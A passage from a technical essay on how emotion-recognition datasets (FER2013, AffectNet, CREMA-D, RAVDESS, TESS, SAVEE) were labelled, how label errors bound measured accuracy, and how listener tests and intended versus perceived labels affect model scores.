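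The other half of the images isn't necessarily bad. The researchers write that they use this many images "up to this time", so some of the rest may be waiting for ratings, and they don't say how many they removed for each reason. The ratings weren't independent of the old labels, because the annotators' training covered how FER2013's categories relate to the three scales. The researchers' chart puts surprise at −1.6 for valence, nearly as unpleasant as disgust at −1.8, so anyone who followed it would have rated a delighted, open-mouthed face as unpleasant.

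For comparison, Kim and Wallraven relabelled part of AffectNet, a larger set of web photos in which a single annotator had labelled each image. Thirteen people chose among eight categories for 800 images, 100 from each original category. Agreement with the original labels was very poor for these images. Only 16.75 percent of the 10,400 votes matched, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if people had ignored the photos.

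But a trained annotator had picked those 800 images because they looked confusing, so the figure can't be applied to AffectNet's other 419,000 or so images. The direction of the changes is more useful. People moved votes towards neutral and happy and away from contempt, fear, sadness and disgust, much as FER+ shrank the fear category. They also agreed far more about how pleasant an expression looked (average correlation 0.87) than about its category (0.55).

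Mejia-Escobar and colleagues relabelled FER2013 without human annotators. They trained a network on the original labels, kept only the images whose labels matched its predictions, and retrained it on those. After five rounds, 27,567 of the 35,886 images remained and the network matched 97.7 percent of the labels in its validation set. They then used this network to relabel the whole dataset. A fresh copy of the same network matched 86.71 percent of the new labels, up from 66.26 percent with the old ones.

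That 20-point gain is very weak evidence that the new labels are better, because the model helped to set the labels it was scored on. Suppose the first network tended to call every open mouth "surprise". The filtering would discard the open-mouthed faces with other labels, the final round would relabel them as "surprise", and a fresh copy of the network would easily learn the rule and score well. The same process relabelled the validation images, and the researchers left out a separate test set to have more images for filtering. A convincing test would have compared the new labels with human votes, and FER+ had offered ten votes per image since 2016.

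The automatic method cut the number of images labelled fear by a quarter, from 5,121 to 3,842, while neutral grew from 6,198 to 7,074. FER+ shifted the labels in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging. However, a network trained on unbalanced data also tends to assign uncertain images to common categories, so the shift could have happened even if the old fear labels were right.

### How far wrong labels can move a score

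Suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of faces it puts in the correct category, and m its measured accuracy, the share on which it matches the label. For every correctly labelled face, the model gets the same mark under both measures. The two can differ only on the mislabelled faces, so

|m − a| ≤ e

With m = 0.75 and e = 0.2, the true accuracy lies between 55 and 95 percent. Out of 100 test faces, 20 have wrong labels and the model matches 75 labels. The true accuracy is 95 percent if all 75 matches are on correctly labelled faces and the model was also right about the 20 mislabelled ones. It is 55 percent if the model reproduced all 20 wrong labels, because only the remaining 55 matches were correct.

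A single estimate needs an assumption about how the model behaves on mislabelled faces. The simplest is that the model's errors have nothing to do with the label errors, and that its wrong answers fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong categories. The model can then match a label in two ways. It can be right about a correctly labelled face, which happens with probability a(1 − e). Or it can be wrong about a mislabelled face and happen to choose the same wrong category, with probability (1 − a)e/(K − 1). Together:

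m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(K − 1)

Solving for a gives

a = (m − e/(K − 1)) / (1 − e − e/(K − 1))

With seven categories, m = 0.75 and e = 0.2, this is (0.75 − 0.033)/(0.80 − 0.033), or about 93 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates. The lowest rate, 3.4 percent, is the average that Kim and Wallraven cite from a study of labelling errors in several datasets.

| Share of wrong test labels | Possible true accuracy if 75% is measured | Estimate if errors are independent |
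|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 71.6–78.4% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 65–85% | 83.0% |
| 20% | 55–95% | 93.5% |
| 25% | 50–100% | 100% |

The last column can make a model look better than it is, because assuming worse labels turns a mediocre score into an excellent one. The independence assumption is probably false on FER2013. The faces that a search engine and its checkers mislabelled are often the ones between fear and surprise, which are also hard for models. Wrong answers aren't spread evenly either, and the disgust faces that the FER+ network called angry are one example. A model trained on FER2013 can also learn to reproduce the test set's label errors, because its training labels have the same systematic errors.

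Even a moderate tendency to copy the wrong labels puts true accuracy well below the formula's estimate. Suppose that, on the same 100 faces with 20 wrong labels, the model reproduces ten of the wrong labels, is right about eight of the mislabelled faces and gives some third answer on two. If it scores 75, ten of those points come from copied errors and 65 from correct answers on the other 80 faces. Its true accuracy is 65 + 8 = 73 percent, slightly below the measured score and 20 points below the formula's estimate.

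Very high scores help check the assumption that 20 percent of the labels are wrong. If it were true, a perfect model would score 80 percent, and ResEmoteNet's reported 79.79 percent would imply a true accuracy of 99.7 percent under the formula, which is hard to believe for faces this small. Either fewer than 20 percent of the labels are wrong, or the network has learned some of the errors. Above 80 percent, a higher score would require matching more wrong labels. To reach the 96.47 percent reported after training on generated faces, a model would have to match wrong labels on at least 16.47 percent of the test images, so its true accuracy could be at most 83.5 percent.

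All of this assumes that each face has one correct label, so that e has a definite value. For ambiguous faces, correcting the accuracy cannot show which category the model should have chosen. Pandey and colleagues recommend keeping every annotator's vote and reporting, alongside accuracy, how many of a model's errors match at least one annotator's label.

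## How the four speech corpora were recorded and labelled

In CREMA-D, RAVDESS, TESS and SAVEE, researchers told speakers which emotion to express, and that instruction is the usual label even when the performance was poor. FER2013's collectors instead had to guess which emotion each photo showed. The number of poor performances in a speech corpus depends on who spoke, how the researchers prompted them and which takes the researchers kept. The choice of sentences also matters because it determines whether a classifier can identify the emotion from the words.

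### CREMA-D

CREMA-D has by far the most speakers of the four corpora, with 48 men and 43 women aged 20 to 74, who spoke 12 sentences in six emotions (Cao, Cooper and colleagues, 2017, *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*). The actors had to convey that they were experiencing a target emotion while saying a given sentence (Yang, Nayan and colleagues, *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Surgical and Fabric Masks*).

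The file name contains the label. In 1001_DFA_ANG_XX, the example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CREMA-D (Crowd-sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset)*, 1001 identifies the actor, DFA stands for "Don't forget a jacket", ANG for anger, and XX for an unspecified intensity.

The intensity codes are low, medium, high and unspecified. Livingstone and Russo report that the actors performed only one sentence at three set intensities and the other 11 without any instruction about intensity. A listing of the clips on Hugging Face fits this, with three angry versions of "It's eleven o'clock" for an actor and one of "Don't forget a jacket". *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* describes the codes as four levels spread fairly evenly over the clips, which conflicts with both sources.

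The clip count is also consistent with this. Eleven sentences in six emotions make 66 clips per actor. "It's eleven o'clock" adds 15 clips, for five emotions at three intensities, and presumably one neutral clip. At 82 clips each, 91 actors would produce 7,462 clips, 20 more than the corpus contains. So about 82 percent of the clips have no set intensity, and an actor could have whispered or shouted them. A test of how well a model detects mild anger can use at most 91 clips recorded with that instruction, all of the same sentence.

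The count also shows that CREMA-D's builders kept a clip for nearly every combination of actor, sentence and emotion, so they can't have thrown out many weak performances. They may have asked actors to repeat some sentences, but an actor who couldn't sound disgusted still has about a dozen clips labelled "disgust". I expect this makes the emotions in CREMA-D harder for listeners and models to recognise than those in a corpus whose builders kept only the best actors.

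CREMA-D also offers labels based on perceived emotion. Each of 2,443 online raters judged 30 clips from the sound alone, 30 from the silent video and 30 from both, giving each clip about ten ratings per format. A clip can therefore have four different labels: the emotion the actor was told to express, and the most common answer in each format. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* uses the answers from people who only heard the clip. It notes that many earlier speech studies used the answers from people who also saw the face, or didn't specify which answers they used.

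Suppose an actor scowls while speaking in a level voice. People who watch the video choose anger, and people who only listen choose neutral. A speech model scored against the viewers' label would have to detect anger that only the video shows. Using the emotion the actor was told to portray as the label creates the same problem, because the instruction covered both face and voice. Yang and colleagues' classifier, trained on the sound alone, reached an unweighted average recall of 59 percent on speakers outside its training data. Adding facial measurements raised that to 76 percent and raised recall for fear from 49 to 65 percent, so at least some of the acted emotion was easier to detect in the face than in the voice.

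### RAVDESS

Livingstone and Russo were much more selective. Fifty-eight professional actors auditioned by performing one example of every emotion in speech and song. Three investigators rated the videos for accuracy, intensity and genuineness, and invited back the 24 actors with the highest total scores, 12 men and 12 women aged 21 to 33.

Each actor then spent up to four hours in a studio. For every emotion, the researchers gave a description and a short story for each of two intensities, normal and strong. The actors could take as long as they needed to get into the emotional state, using whatever technique they had trained in. A screen showed the sentence and emotion for 4.5 seconds, followed by a countdown, and the actor then had 4.8 seconds to speak. Two operators watched from the next room. If both found a take ambiguous, they gave feedback but never told the actors how to express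 an emotion.

The actors spoke only two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door". Livingstone and Russo matched these for number of syllables and for how common and familiar the words are. After the session, the three investigators removed takes with hand gestures or wrong words and agreed on the best two of those that clearly conveyed the emotion and intensity. Each actor has 60 spoken clips: two takes of two sentences in seven emotions at two intensities, plus four neutral clips. The pairs of similar takes can raise test scores, depending on how researchers split the data into training and test sets.

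As in CREMA-D, the file name gives the emotion the actor was told to express. In 03-01-06-01-02-01-12, the third number, 06, means fearful. The other numbers, in order, mean a sound-only file, speech, normal intensity, the "dogs" sentence, the first of two takes, and actor 12.

Choosing the clearest takes makes sense for psychologists, who want a "fearful" clip to sound fearful to the people in their experiment, but it makes a classifier's test easier than ordinary speech would. Suppose an actor sounds clearly frightened in 60 percent of attempts, and researchers record two and keep the clearer one. The kept clip is unclear only if both attempts were, so 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 percent of the kept clips are clear. With three attempts, it would be about 94 percent. A model trained on such clips gets few examples of slightly frightened voices, and its test score doesn't show how well it would recognise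 them.

The filtering of takes in RAVDESS was a weaker check on sound than on video, because the investigators judged the face and voice together and the sound-only clips are the soundtracks of the same takes. A take could pass because of a frightened face even if the voice alone was ambiguous. The investigators also knew which emotion the actor was aiming for, much as FER2013's checkers knew the search term, and someone who expects fear can easily hear it in an unsteady voice.

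### TESS

TESS came from hearing research. Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller point out in *Effects of Emotional Content and Emotional Voice on Speech Intelligibility* that standard hearing tests use artificially neutral voices. They wanted an emotional version of one such test to see whether tone of voice affects how well people make out words. The test has 200 one-syllable words, each spoken after "Say the word".

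Two actresses from the Toronto area, aged 26 and 64, recorded all 200 items in seven emotions. The experimenter directed the sessions and tried to make the two women's styles similar, so the recordings give a classifier even less variety than two speakers normally would. Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller report in *Recognition of Emotional Speech for Younger and Older Talkers* that each actress recorded for about 20 hours. The experimenter asked for repeats until she judged that the recording conveyed the emotion.

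The younger actress recorded 2,607 takes and the older one 3,004. The final corpus has 1,400 from each, about half of the recordings. For every item, three undergraduates and the experimenter each picked the take that best represented the emotion. The experimenter's choice matched at least one student's for 80 percent of the younger actress's items and 92 percent of the older one's.

Those percentages are not good evidence that the raters heard the same thing, because there were only about two takes per item to choose from. If there were exactly two and everyone picked at random, the experimenter would match at least one of three students 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent of the time. The earlier paper reports that at least two of the three raters agreed on over 90 percent of the sentences, but with two takes this would always happen. The raters were also comparing takes of a known emotion, so their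 agreement wouldn't show that a new listener could recognise it.

Each actress finished all the items in one emotion before starting the next, which could be a problem for machine learning. Sessions lasted three to four hours, so 20 hours of recording would have taken roughly five to seven sessions for seven emotions, and many emotions probably had a day almost to themselves. If an actress sat slightly closer to the microphone on the day she recorded anger, all 200 of her angry clips would share that difference. A classifier could use the difference, which a listener would ignore, to recognise "anger" without learning anything about angry voices. Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller don't describe any check for this, and a hearing researcher would have had little reason to make one. RAVDESS's actors also worked through one emotion at a time, but they recorded all their speech in one sitting.

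### SAVEE

Jackson and Haq built SAVEE as a step towards an automatic emotion recognition system. The speakers were four men aged 27 to 31, postgraduate students and researchers at the University of Surrey. A monitor showed each man the sentence along with a video clip and three pictures illustrating the emotion. If necessary, he repeated the sentence until he had expressed the emotion properly, though the University of Surrey's description of the design doesn't specify who judged this. The researchers split the sentences into three groups with every emotion in each, so that tiredness wouldn't affect one emotion more than the others. This also makes it harder for a classifier to use the recording session as a clue to the emotion, as it might in TESS.

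Speakers who are shown an example may copy it, which would make the four voices more alike than those of four men who were actually frightened. Busso (2008) argues that the main weakness of acted corpora may be researchers' ad hoc ways of prompting the actors, not the use of actors. Busso (2017) describes an alternative in which two actors improvise a scene that leads one of them to say the required sentence. The speakers in the four corpora here had no partner to react to.

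SAVEE's sentences are a bigger problem because they are not all the same across emotions. In the other three corpora, speakers say the same sentences in every emotion, so a classifier can't predict the label from a transcript. They are therefore good for testing whether a model uses vocal cues, and *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) uses all three to separate those cues from the words. However, a model trained on them doesn't learn to recognise emotion from words, although "get out of my house" would help most people recognise anger.

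SAVEE takes its sentences from TIMIT, a standard collection for speech research, and many of them occur with only one emotion. Each emotion has 15 sentences. Three, such as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", are common to all the emotions. Two are specific to the emotion, such as "Call an ambulance for medical assistance" for fear. The other ten are generic sentences that differ for each emotion. Each speaker also read the common and emotion-specific sentences neutrally, as part of 30 neutral recordings.

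A program could exploit this without detecting any emotion in the voice, by memorising which labels go with each sentence in the training data and guessing between them when there are several. The table shows how it would perform on the 120 clips of a new speaker, assuming that all four men read the same list and that the remaining 15 neutral sentences occur only as neutral.

| Sentences | Clips per speaker | Correct from the words alone |
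|---|---|---|
| Generic sentences, each with one emotion | 60 | 60 |
| Sentences read only neutrally | 15 | 15 |
| Emotion-specific sentences, each also read neutrally | 24 | 12 |
| Common sentences, read in all seven categories | 21 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | 90 |

A program that memorised the sentences would match 75 percent of the labels, compared with 61 percent for CVSSP's own baseline on new speakers. Testing the program on a speaker outside the training data doesn't prevent this, because the new speaker reads the same sentences.

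No real classifier works exactly like this, and the score alone doesn't show how much a model relies on the sentences. But the large networks now in use were trained on huge amounts of speech, so their output can contain a lot of information about which words someone spoke. Even simple features such as duration differ between sentences. Researchers could rule out reliance on the sentences by keeping some of them out of the training data, or by testing on the three common sentences, which appear with every label. That second test would be very small, because the common sentences provide only 84 clips across the four speakers.

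### Which sounds separate the emotions in RAVDESS

Because the words are fixed, a classifier has to rely on how the voice sounds. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, measured pitch, loudness and duration in all 1,440 sound-only speech clips. They compared each emotional clip with the same actor's neutral speech so that a naturally high or loud voice wouldn't be mistaken for emotion.

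In the normal-intensity clips, pitch varied most within a sentence for surprise. It varied more for anger, disgust and happiness than for calm, sadness and fear. The actors kept their pitch fairly steady when portraying fear, although Major and Chatterjee had expected it to vary a lot, as it does in happiness.

Average pitch separates some emotions that pitch variation doesn't, but several pairs overlap. For the men, happiness, anger and fear didn't differ significantly in average pitch, and neither did sadness and disgust, or sadness and calm. For the women, the overlapping pairs were happiness and anger, surprise and fear, and every pairing of disgust, sadness and calm. Because happiness and anger overlap for both sexes, a model that relied on average pitch would struggle to tell them apart.

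Men and women also distinguished anger from fear differently. The men's anger and fear had similar average pitch, but their anger had more pitch variation in the strong clips. The women's anger and fear differed in average pitch, but not in pitch variation in those clips. A rule learned from one sex could therefore fail on the other.

Loudness and duration help distinguish some of the remaining pairs. Disgusted clips were significantly longer than sad ones. Strong clips were longer than normal ones, and for most emotions they also varied more in loudness. Sadness usually slows speech, but while strong sad clips were longer than strong surprised ones, sad clips were no longer than happy ones at either intensity. Major and Chatterjee suspect the timing instructions caused this, and a fixed 4.8-second window leaves little room to speak slowly. Loudness is easier to use in RAVDESS than it would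 be on a phone, because the microphone was always 20 centimetres from the actor and the editing preserved the differences in volume.

Major and Chatterjee found at least one significant difference between even the most similar emotions. These are differences in averages, so they don't mean that a classifier can sort individual clips. For example, if disgusted clips were longer than sad ones by half a standard deviation, the difference would be highly significant with 192 clips of each. But someone who sorted the clips by the best cut-off in length would get only about 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

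Emotion explains only part of the variation in these sounds. The table gives the percentage of total variation explained by the fixed factors in Major and Chatterjee's statistical models (emotion, the speaker's sex, the sentence, and first or second take) and the percentage added by differences between individual speakers. For duration and loudness variation, the fixed factors also include intensity.

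| Cue | Intensity | Fixed factors | Added by individual speakers | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | Normal | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Average pitch | Strong | 69 | 24 | 7 |
| Pitch variation | Normal | 36 | 9 | 55 |
| Pitch variation | Strong | 27 | 10 | 63 |
| Average loudness | Normal | 51 | 34 | 15 |
| Average loudness | Strong | 71 | 21 | 8 |
| Loudness variation | Both | 56 | 21 | 23 |
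| Duration | Both | 26 | 26 | 48 |

Speakers differ most in average loudness at normal intensity, where they add 34 points. One actor may get louder when angry while another stays quiet and speaks through their teeth. Pitch variation and duration have large unexplained shares, which means they change a lot even when the same actor repeats the same emotion.

The table probably makes classification look easier than it is. The fixed factors include more than emotion. Women raised their average pitch more than men did, relative to their neutral speech, and that difference counts towards the 75 percent. Major and Chatterjee also had a neutral recording of every speaker for comparison. A classifier given one clip from an unfamiliar speaker usually has no such recording, so it can't distinguish a frightened speaker from one whose voice is naturally high.

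The "kids" sentence also varied more in pitch and loudness than the "dogs" sentence, even though Livingstone and Russo had matched the two carefully. In the normal-intensity clips, the second take had a higher average pitch than the first. Neither difference reveals the emotion label, because every emotion has both sentences and both takes, but each adds variation that a model has to learn to ignore.

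Major and Chatterjee didn't analyse timbre, the quality that makes a voice sound harsh or breathy, so a classifier may have useful cues that their study leaves out. They also warn that actors on camera may express part of the emotion with their faces and vary their pitch less than they would in a sound-only recording. That could make emotion harder to recognise from the voices in RAVDESS than from those in TESS, whose actresses could express it only with their voices.

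## How often listeners hear the emotion the actor intended

Actors' voices differ measurably between emotions. To test whether listeners can also name the intended emotion, researchers play the clips to people who don't know the actor's instruction, ask them to pick an emotion from a list, and count how many answers match the intended one. All four speech corpora were tested this way by their creators. From sound alone, the match rates ranged from 41 to 82 percent.

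| Corpus | Raters | Answer options | Sound only (%) | Silent video (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 2,443 people online | 6 | 40.9 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| RAVDESS speech, normal intensity | 247 students | 8, plus "None of these are correct" | 58 | 70 | 77 |
| RAVDESS speech, strong intensity | The same students | The same | 67 | 75 | 83 |
| TESS | 56 students | 7 | 82 | No video | No video |
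| SAVEE | 10 students per actor | 7 | 66.5 | 88.0 | 91.8 |

### The four listening tests

CREMA-D, made by Cao and colleagues, had by far the most raters. The company Survey Sampling International supplied them, and they were aged 18 to 89, according to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021). They had to choose one of six emotions for every clip. Each clip has 6 to 12 sound-only judgements, with an average of 9.84 (Wu, Chou and colleagues, *EMO-SUPERB*, 2024).

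The RAVDESS raters were students at Ryerson University in Toronto who took part for course credit. Each judged 298 recordings of speech and song in a soundproof booth with headphones, and every recording got ten ratings. Livingstone and Russo didn't expect anyone to tell calm from neutral, so they accepted either answer for both. On the sound-only speech, Fleiss' kappa was 0.41 at normal intensity and 0.52 at strong intensity, both "moderate" agreement.

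The 58 percent for normal intensity includes the neutral clips, which have no strong version and for which raters chose the intended emotion 91 percent of the time. Without them, the rate is 53 percent. Without calm as well, leaving the six basic emotions, raters chose the intended emotion for about 49 percent of the normal-intensity clips and 66 percent of the strong ones.

Livingstone and Russo also had 72 other students judge 102 recordings, take a 20-minute break and judge the same recordings again. For speech in all three formats, the kappa between a person's first and second answers was 0.70 at normal intensity and 0.76 at strong intensity. Between different people, it was 0.53 and 0.62. So a good part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in how people interpret the clips, since careless answers would also have lowered people's agreement with themselves. Some students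 probably remembered their first answers, which may have widened the gap somewhat.

For TESS, Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller tested 56 undergraduates who had normal hearing and spoke English as their first language. Each heard only one of the two actresses and chose the emotion on a touch screen. The students chose the intended emotion 82 percent of the time, and the rates for the two actresses didn't differ significantly. Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller note that reviews of similar studies had found rates of 55 to 65 percent.

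The SAVEE raters were students at the University of Surrey, as were some of the actors, and some raters knew some of the actors. CVSSP first trained the raters with three pictures, two sound files and a short film clip for each emotion. From sound alone, they chose the intended emotion 66.5 percent of the time on average, with rates from 53.2 percent for one actor to 73.7 percent for another. With sound and video together, at least eight of the ten raters chose the intended emotion for 441 of the 480 clips.

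### Why the four rates can't be ranked

I don't think the table is good evidence that TESS has the clearest voices or CREMA-D the worst actors, because the tests differed in too many respects. For the same reason, I don't think we can learn much from Livingstone and Russo's comparison of their overall sound-only rate of 60 percent, which includes song, with CREMA-D's 41 percent. They call the scores "comparable", though a 19-point gap is large.

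The number of answer options explains little of the 41-point spread in recognition rates. Random guessing would match the intended emotion in 16.7 percent of clips in CREMA-D, 14.3 percent in TESS and SAVEE, and about 13 percent in RAVDESS, allowing for the double credit on calm and neutral. These rates differ by less than 4 points, and CREMA-D, where guessing would succeed most often, has the lowest recognition rate.

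Which options raters are given matters more. CREMA-D's raters couldn't answer "surprise", so they couldn't confuse it with fear, as SAVEE's listeners often did. CREMA-D's raters also had to pick an emotion even when unsure, so they would sometimes be right by luck. Unsure RAVDESS raters could choose "None of these are correct", which always counted as wrong.

The stricter choice of takes in RAVDESS and TESS works in the opposite direction, so the rates partly measure how strict the selection was.

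The raters also had different amounts of help. A TESS listener heard the same woman in all seven emotions and could learn what her neutral voice sounded like. CREMA-D has 91 actors, and each rater judged just 30 audio-only clips, so most voices were probably unfamiliar. SAVEE's raters had training, and the wording of some of its sentences reveals the emotion. The students in Toronto listened in a controlled laboratory, while CREMA-D's raters took part over the internet, presumably using their own speakers.

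To separate these causes, someone would have to play clips from all four corpora to the same listeners with the same list of answers.

### Which emotions listeners recognise

*CHUCKLE* (Singh, Cao and Liu, 2025) gives CREMA-D's match rates by emotion. Cao also led the work on CREMA-D. The CREMA-D rates are for the panel's answer to each clip, while the RAVDESS rates are for single answers, so the columns below can be used to compare emotions within a corpus but not to compare the corpora. All figures are percentages for sound-only speech.

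| Intended emotion | CREMA-D, panel's answer | RAVDESS, normal | RAVDESS, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95.7 | 91 | None recorded |
| Calm | Not included | 79 | 75 |
| Anger | 60.6 | 59 | 91 |
| Fear | 32.0 | 59 | 73 |
| Disgust | 30.0 | 50 | 54 |
| Surprise | Not included | 62 | 74 |
| Happiness | 26.0 | 29 | 44 |
| Sadness | 16.4 | 34 | 62 |

In both corpora, happiness is much harder to recognize from sound than from video. CREMA-D's panel identified 95.6 percent of the happy clips from silent video and 26.0 percent from sound. RAVDESS raters identified 85 percent of the normal-intensity happy clips from video and 29 percent from sound. Actors smile when they play happiness, and a smile evidently changes the face much more than the voice.

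How often listeners recognise sadness depends heavily on how strongly the actor expresses it, for example by sobbing or just talking a bit quietly. In RAVDESS, the recognition rate for sadness almost doubled from normal to strong intensity. In CREMA-D, where most clips have no set intensity, even people who both saw and heard the actor recognised only 32.3 percent of the sad clips. But in TESS, sadness and anger had the highest rates, and disgust and pleasant surprise had the lowest. There is therefore no general rate at which listeners recognise a sad voice.

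Listeners often mistook weak emotions for no emotion. Across all RAVDESS recordings, raters labelled 17 percent of sad performances and 14 percent of happy ones as neutral or calm. They also mistook 19 percent of calm performances for happy ones. SAVEE's listeners confused disgust with neutral, fear with sadness and surprise, and happiness with surprise.

This tendency explains why combining listeners' votes hardly helps in CREMA-D. In the Italian corpus described earlier, panels of five raised the match rate by about 13 points, but for CREMA-D's sound-only clips, voting raised it only from 40.9 to 41.6 percent. Voting removes scattered errors but reinforces errors that most people share. If 30 percent of listeners hear the intended sadness in a clip and 50 percent hear a neutral voice, a bigger panel will answer "neutral" even more reliably.

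### The unbiased hit rate

A rater who answers "neutral" whenever unsure will label almost every neutral clip correctly. The unbiased hit rate corrects for this by multiplying recall by precision, which falls with each wrong "neutral" answer.

Suppose two raters each hear 100 clips, 20 of which are neutral. One of them answers "neutral" 60 times and the other 24 times.

| Rater | Neutral clips recognised | Recall | Precision | Unbiased hit rate |
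|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "neutral" 60 times | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Answers "neutral" 24 times | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The first rater has higher recall for neutral voices, but two in three of this rater's "neutral" answers are wrong. Unlike recall, the unbiased hit rate accounts for these wrong answers.

In RAVDESS speech, over all formats, neutral had the highest uncorrected rate (0.87), followed by anger (0.81). After the correction, anger had the highest rate (0.64) and neutral had 0.60. The correction lowered the sound-only rates from 0.58 to 0.43 at normal intensity and from 0.67 to 0.50 at strong intensity. The corrected rates aren't accuracies, and chance is also much lower on this scale, because someone guessing evenly among eight equally common emotions would get 0.125 × 0.125, or about 0.016.

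CREMA-D's 95.7 percent hit rate for neutral, about 1,040 of the 1,087 neutral clips, needs the same correction. If the panel had also answered "neutral" for 2,000 other clips, precision would be 1,040/3,040, or 34 percent, and the unbiased hit rate would be about 0.33.

### Intended or perceived labels in CREMA-D

Anyone training a speech model on CREMA-D has to decide whether the correct answer is the emotion in the actor's instruction or the one that listeners heard. Singh and colleagues sorted all 7,442 clips by comparing the two:

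- On 3,099 clips (41.6 percent), listeners clearly favoured one emotion and it was the intended one.
- On 3,699 clips (49.7 percent), they clearly favoured a different emotion.
- On 644 clips (8.7 percent), no emotion clearly won. Several listeners still chose the intended emotion on 464 of these.

So switching from intended to perceived labels changes half of the labels and leaves another 9 percent of clips without a single label. Among the 6,798 clips where one emotion got the most votes from listeners, a model that always gave the intended emotion would match the listeners' choice on 3,099, or 46 percent. A model that perfectly imitated the listeners would also score 46 percent against the intended labels on those clips.

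Switching from the intended labels to the listeners' labels also makes the classes less balanced. The intended labels are nearly even, with about 1,271 clips for each of five emotions and 1,087 for neutral. Listeners agree with the intended label for only about 208 of the sad clips and 330 of the happy ones. Most of the others probably become neutral, given how listeners treat weak emotions. If three in five of the clips whose labels change became neutral, neutral would make up about 48 percent of the clips with a clear winner among listeners. A program that always answered "neutral" would then be about 48 percent accurate, compared with under 15 percent on the intended labels.

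In their paper on the Mandarin corpus *MES-P*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue for keeping labels for both the emotion the speaker intended and the emotion listeners heard. They object to the common practice of rejecting clips in which most raters don't hear the intended emotion, because misunderstandings happen in real conversations too. Researchers can use the two labels to study how well speakers express emotions and how well listeners understand them, which they can't do with a corpus that keeps only the clips where the labels agree.

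Researchers differ on whether to treat the emotion the actor intended or the one raters perceived as the correct label. Keesing, Watson and Witbrock, in *Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Spoken Emotion Recognition*, tested models on 15 corpora. They used the intended emotion for CREMA-D and the raters' labels for IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV, two corpora of acted conversations, so the scores in their results table don't all measure the same thing. For CREMA-D, Wu and colleagues and *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* used only the votes of people who heard the clips without seeing them.

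The table shows the best score in three studies of CREMA-D. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six emotions.

| Study | Label the model must match | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Keesing and colleagues | Intended emotion | UAR of 67.0% |
| Singh and colleagues | Apparently the intended emotion | Average accuracy per emotion of 68.3%, on speakers also in the training data |
| Wu and colleagues | Every emotion with more than a sixth of the listeners' votes | Macro-F1 of 0.676 |

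The CREMA-D scores in these papers aren't directly comparable, even where they look similar, because the labels in the first two rows conflict with what listeners heard on half of the clips. A model with the score in the first row may therefore be wrong about what listeners heard far more often than a model with the score in the last row. Models trained on the intended labels can also match those labels more often than listeners do, which I'll discuss along with how researchers split the data.

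### Training on listeners' votes

Wu and colleagues trained on the full distribution of listeners' votes instead of only the winning label. If four of eight listeners choose neutral, two anger and two sadness, the target starts as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The researchers then smoothed the target by sharing 5 percent of the total equally among all the categories. With six categories, neutral falls to about 0.48, anger and sadness to about 0.25 each, and the three unchosen emotions get 0.008 each. This avoids giving an emotion zero probability just because none of the eight listeners chose it.

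Their test is cruder than their training because it ignores the exact proportions. An emotion counts as correct if more than one sixth of the listeners chose it, so this clip has three correct labels. The same threshold applies to the model's output. A model that gave 0.7 to neutral and 0.25 to anger would be marked wrong for missing sadness but not penalized for overstating neutral.

Ten votes are also a small sample. If 30 percent of all potential listeners would hear sadness in a clip, there's a 15 percent chance that at most one of the ten who vote will hear it, in which case sadness isn't among the correct labels. A model that predicted sadness would then lose points, even though 30 percent of listeners would hear it.

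*Stimulus Modality Matters* (Chou, Wu and Lee, 2024) compared CREMA-D's three sets of votes, which came from people who saw and heard a clip, only saw it, or only heard it. The paper measured similarity with a coefficient that is 1 when two sets of vote shares are identical. Votes from people who saw and heard a clip had a similarity of 0.81 to votes from people who only saw it, and 0.57 to votes from people who only heard it. So when people can see and hear the actor, their answers mostly follow the face.

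Chou and colleagues then trained the same speech model on each set of votes and tested it on all three. The model received only sound in every case. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Votes used for training | Tested on votes from sound only | Tested on votes from silent video | Tested on votes from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.712 | 0.563 | 0.642 |
| Silent video | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.675 |
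| Both | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.708 |
| All three sets combined | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.709 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that sound-only votes are the best training labels for speech models. That's true for predicting what a listener would hear, for example on a phone call. But votes from people who both saw and heard the actor were better training labels, by a similar margin, for predicting such people's answers (0.708 against 0.642). The table shows that a model does best when its training and test labels come from the same kind of rater, so a paper that doesn't name the kind omits a detail that can change the score by about six points.

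The researchers also found that sound-only votes gave the highest score for nine of 15 models. This is weaker evidence than the table, because they scored each model on the same kind of votes it had trained on, so the highest scores may just reflect an easier test.

All of these results come from single training runs on one corpus, and the exact margins may not be reliable. Wu and colleagues had already tested most of the same models on CREMA-D's sound-only votes. For most models the two papers' scores agree to within 0.001, but WavLM, the model in the table above, scored 0.673 in the earlier paper and 0.712 in the later one. That unexplained difference is more than half the size of the gap between sound-only training and training on both.

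Researchers can also use listeners' votes to choose the order in which a model sees its training clips. Singh and colleagues assumed that clips that are hard for people are also hard for networks, and started training with the easy ones. They tried scoring difficulty by the share of raters who chose the intended emotion and by entropy, which is zero when all raters agree and grows as their votes spread out. If an actor tries to sound sad and all ten listeners answer "neutral", the clip is as hard as possible by the first score and as easy as possible by the second.

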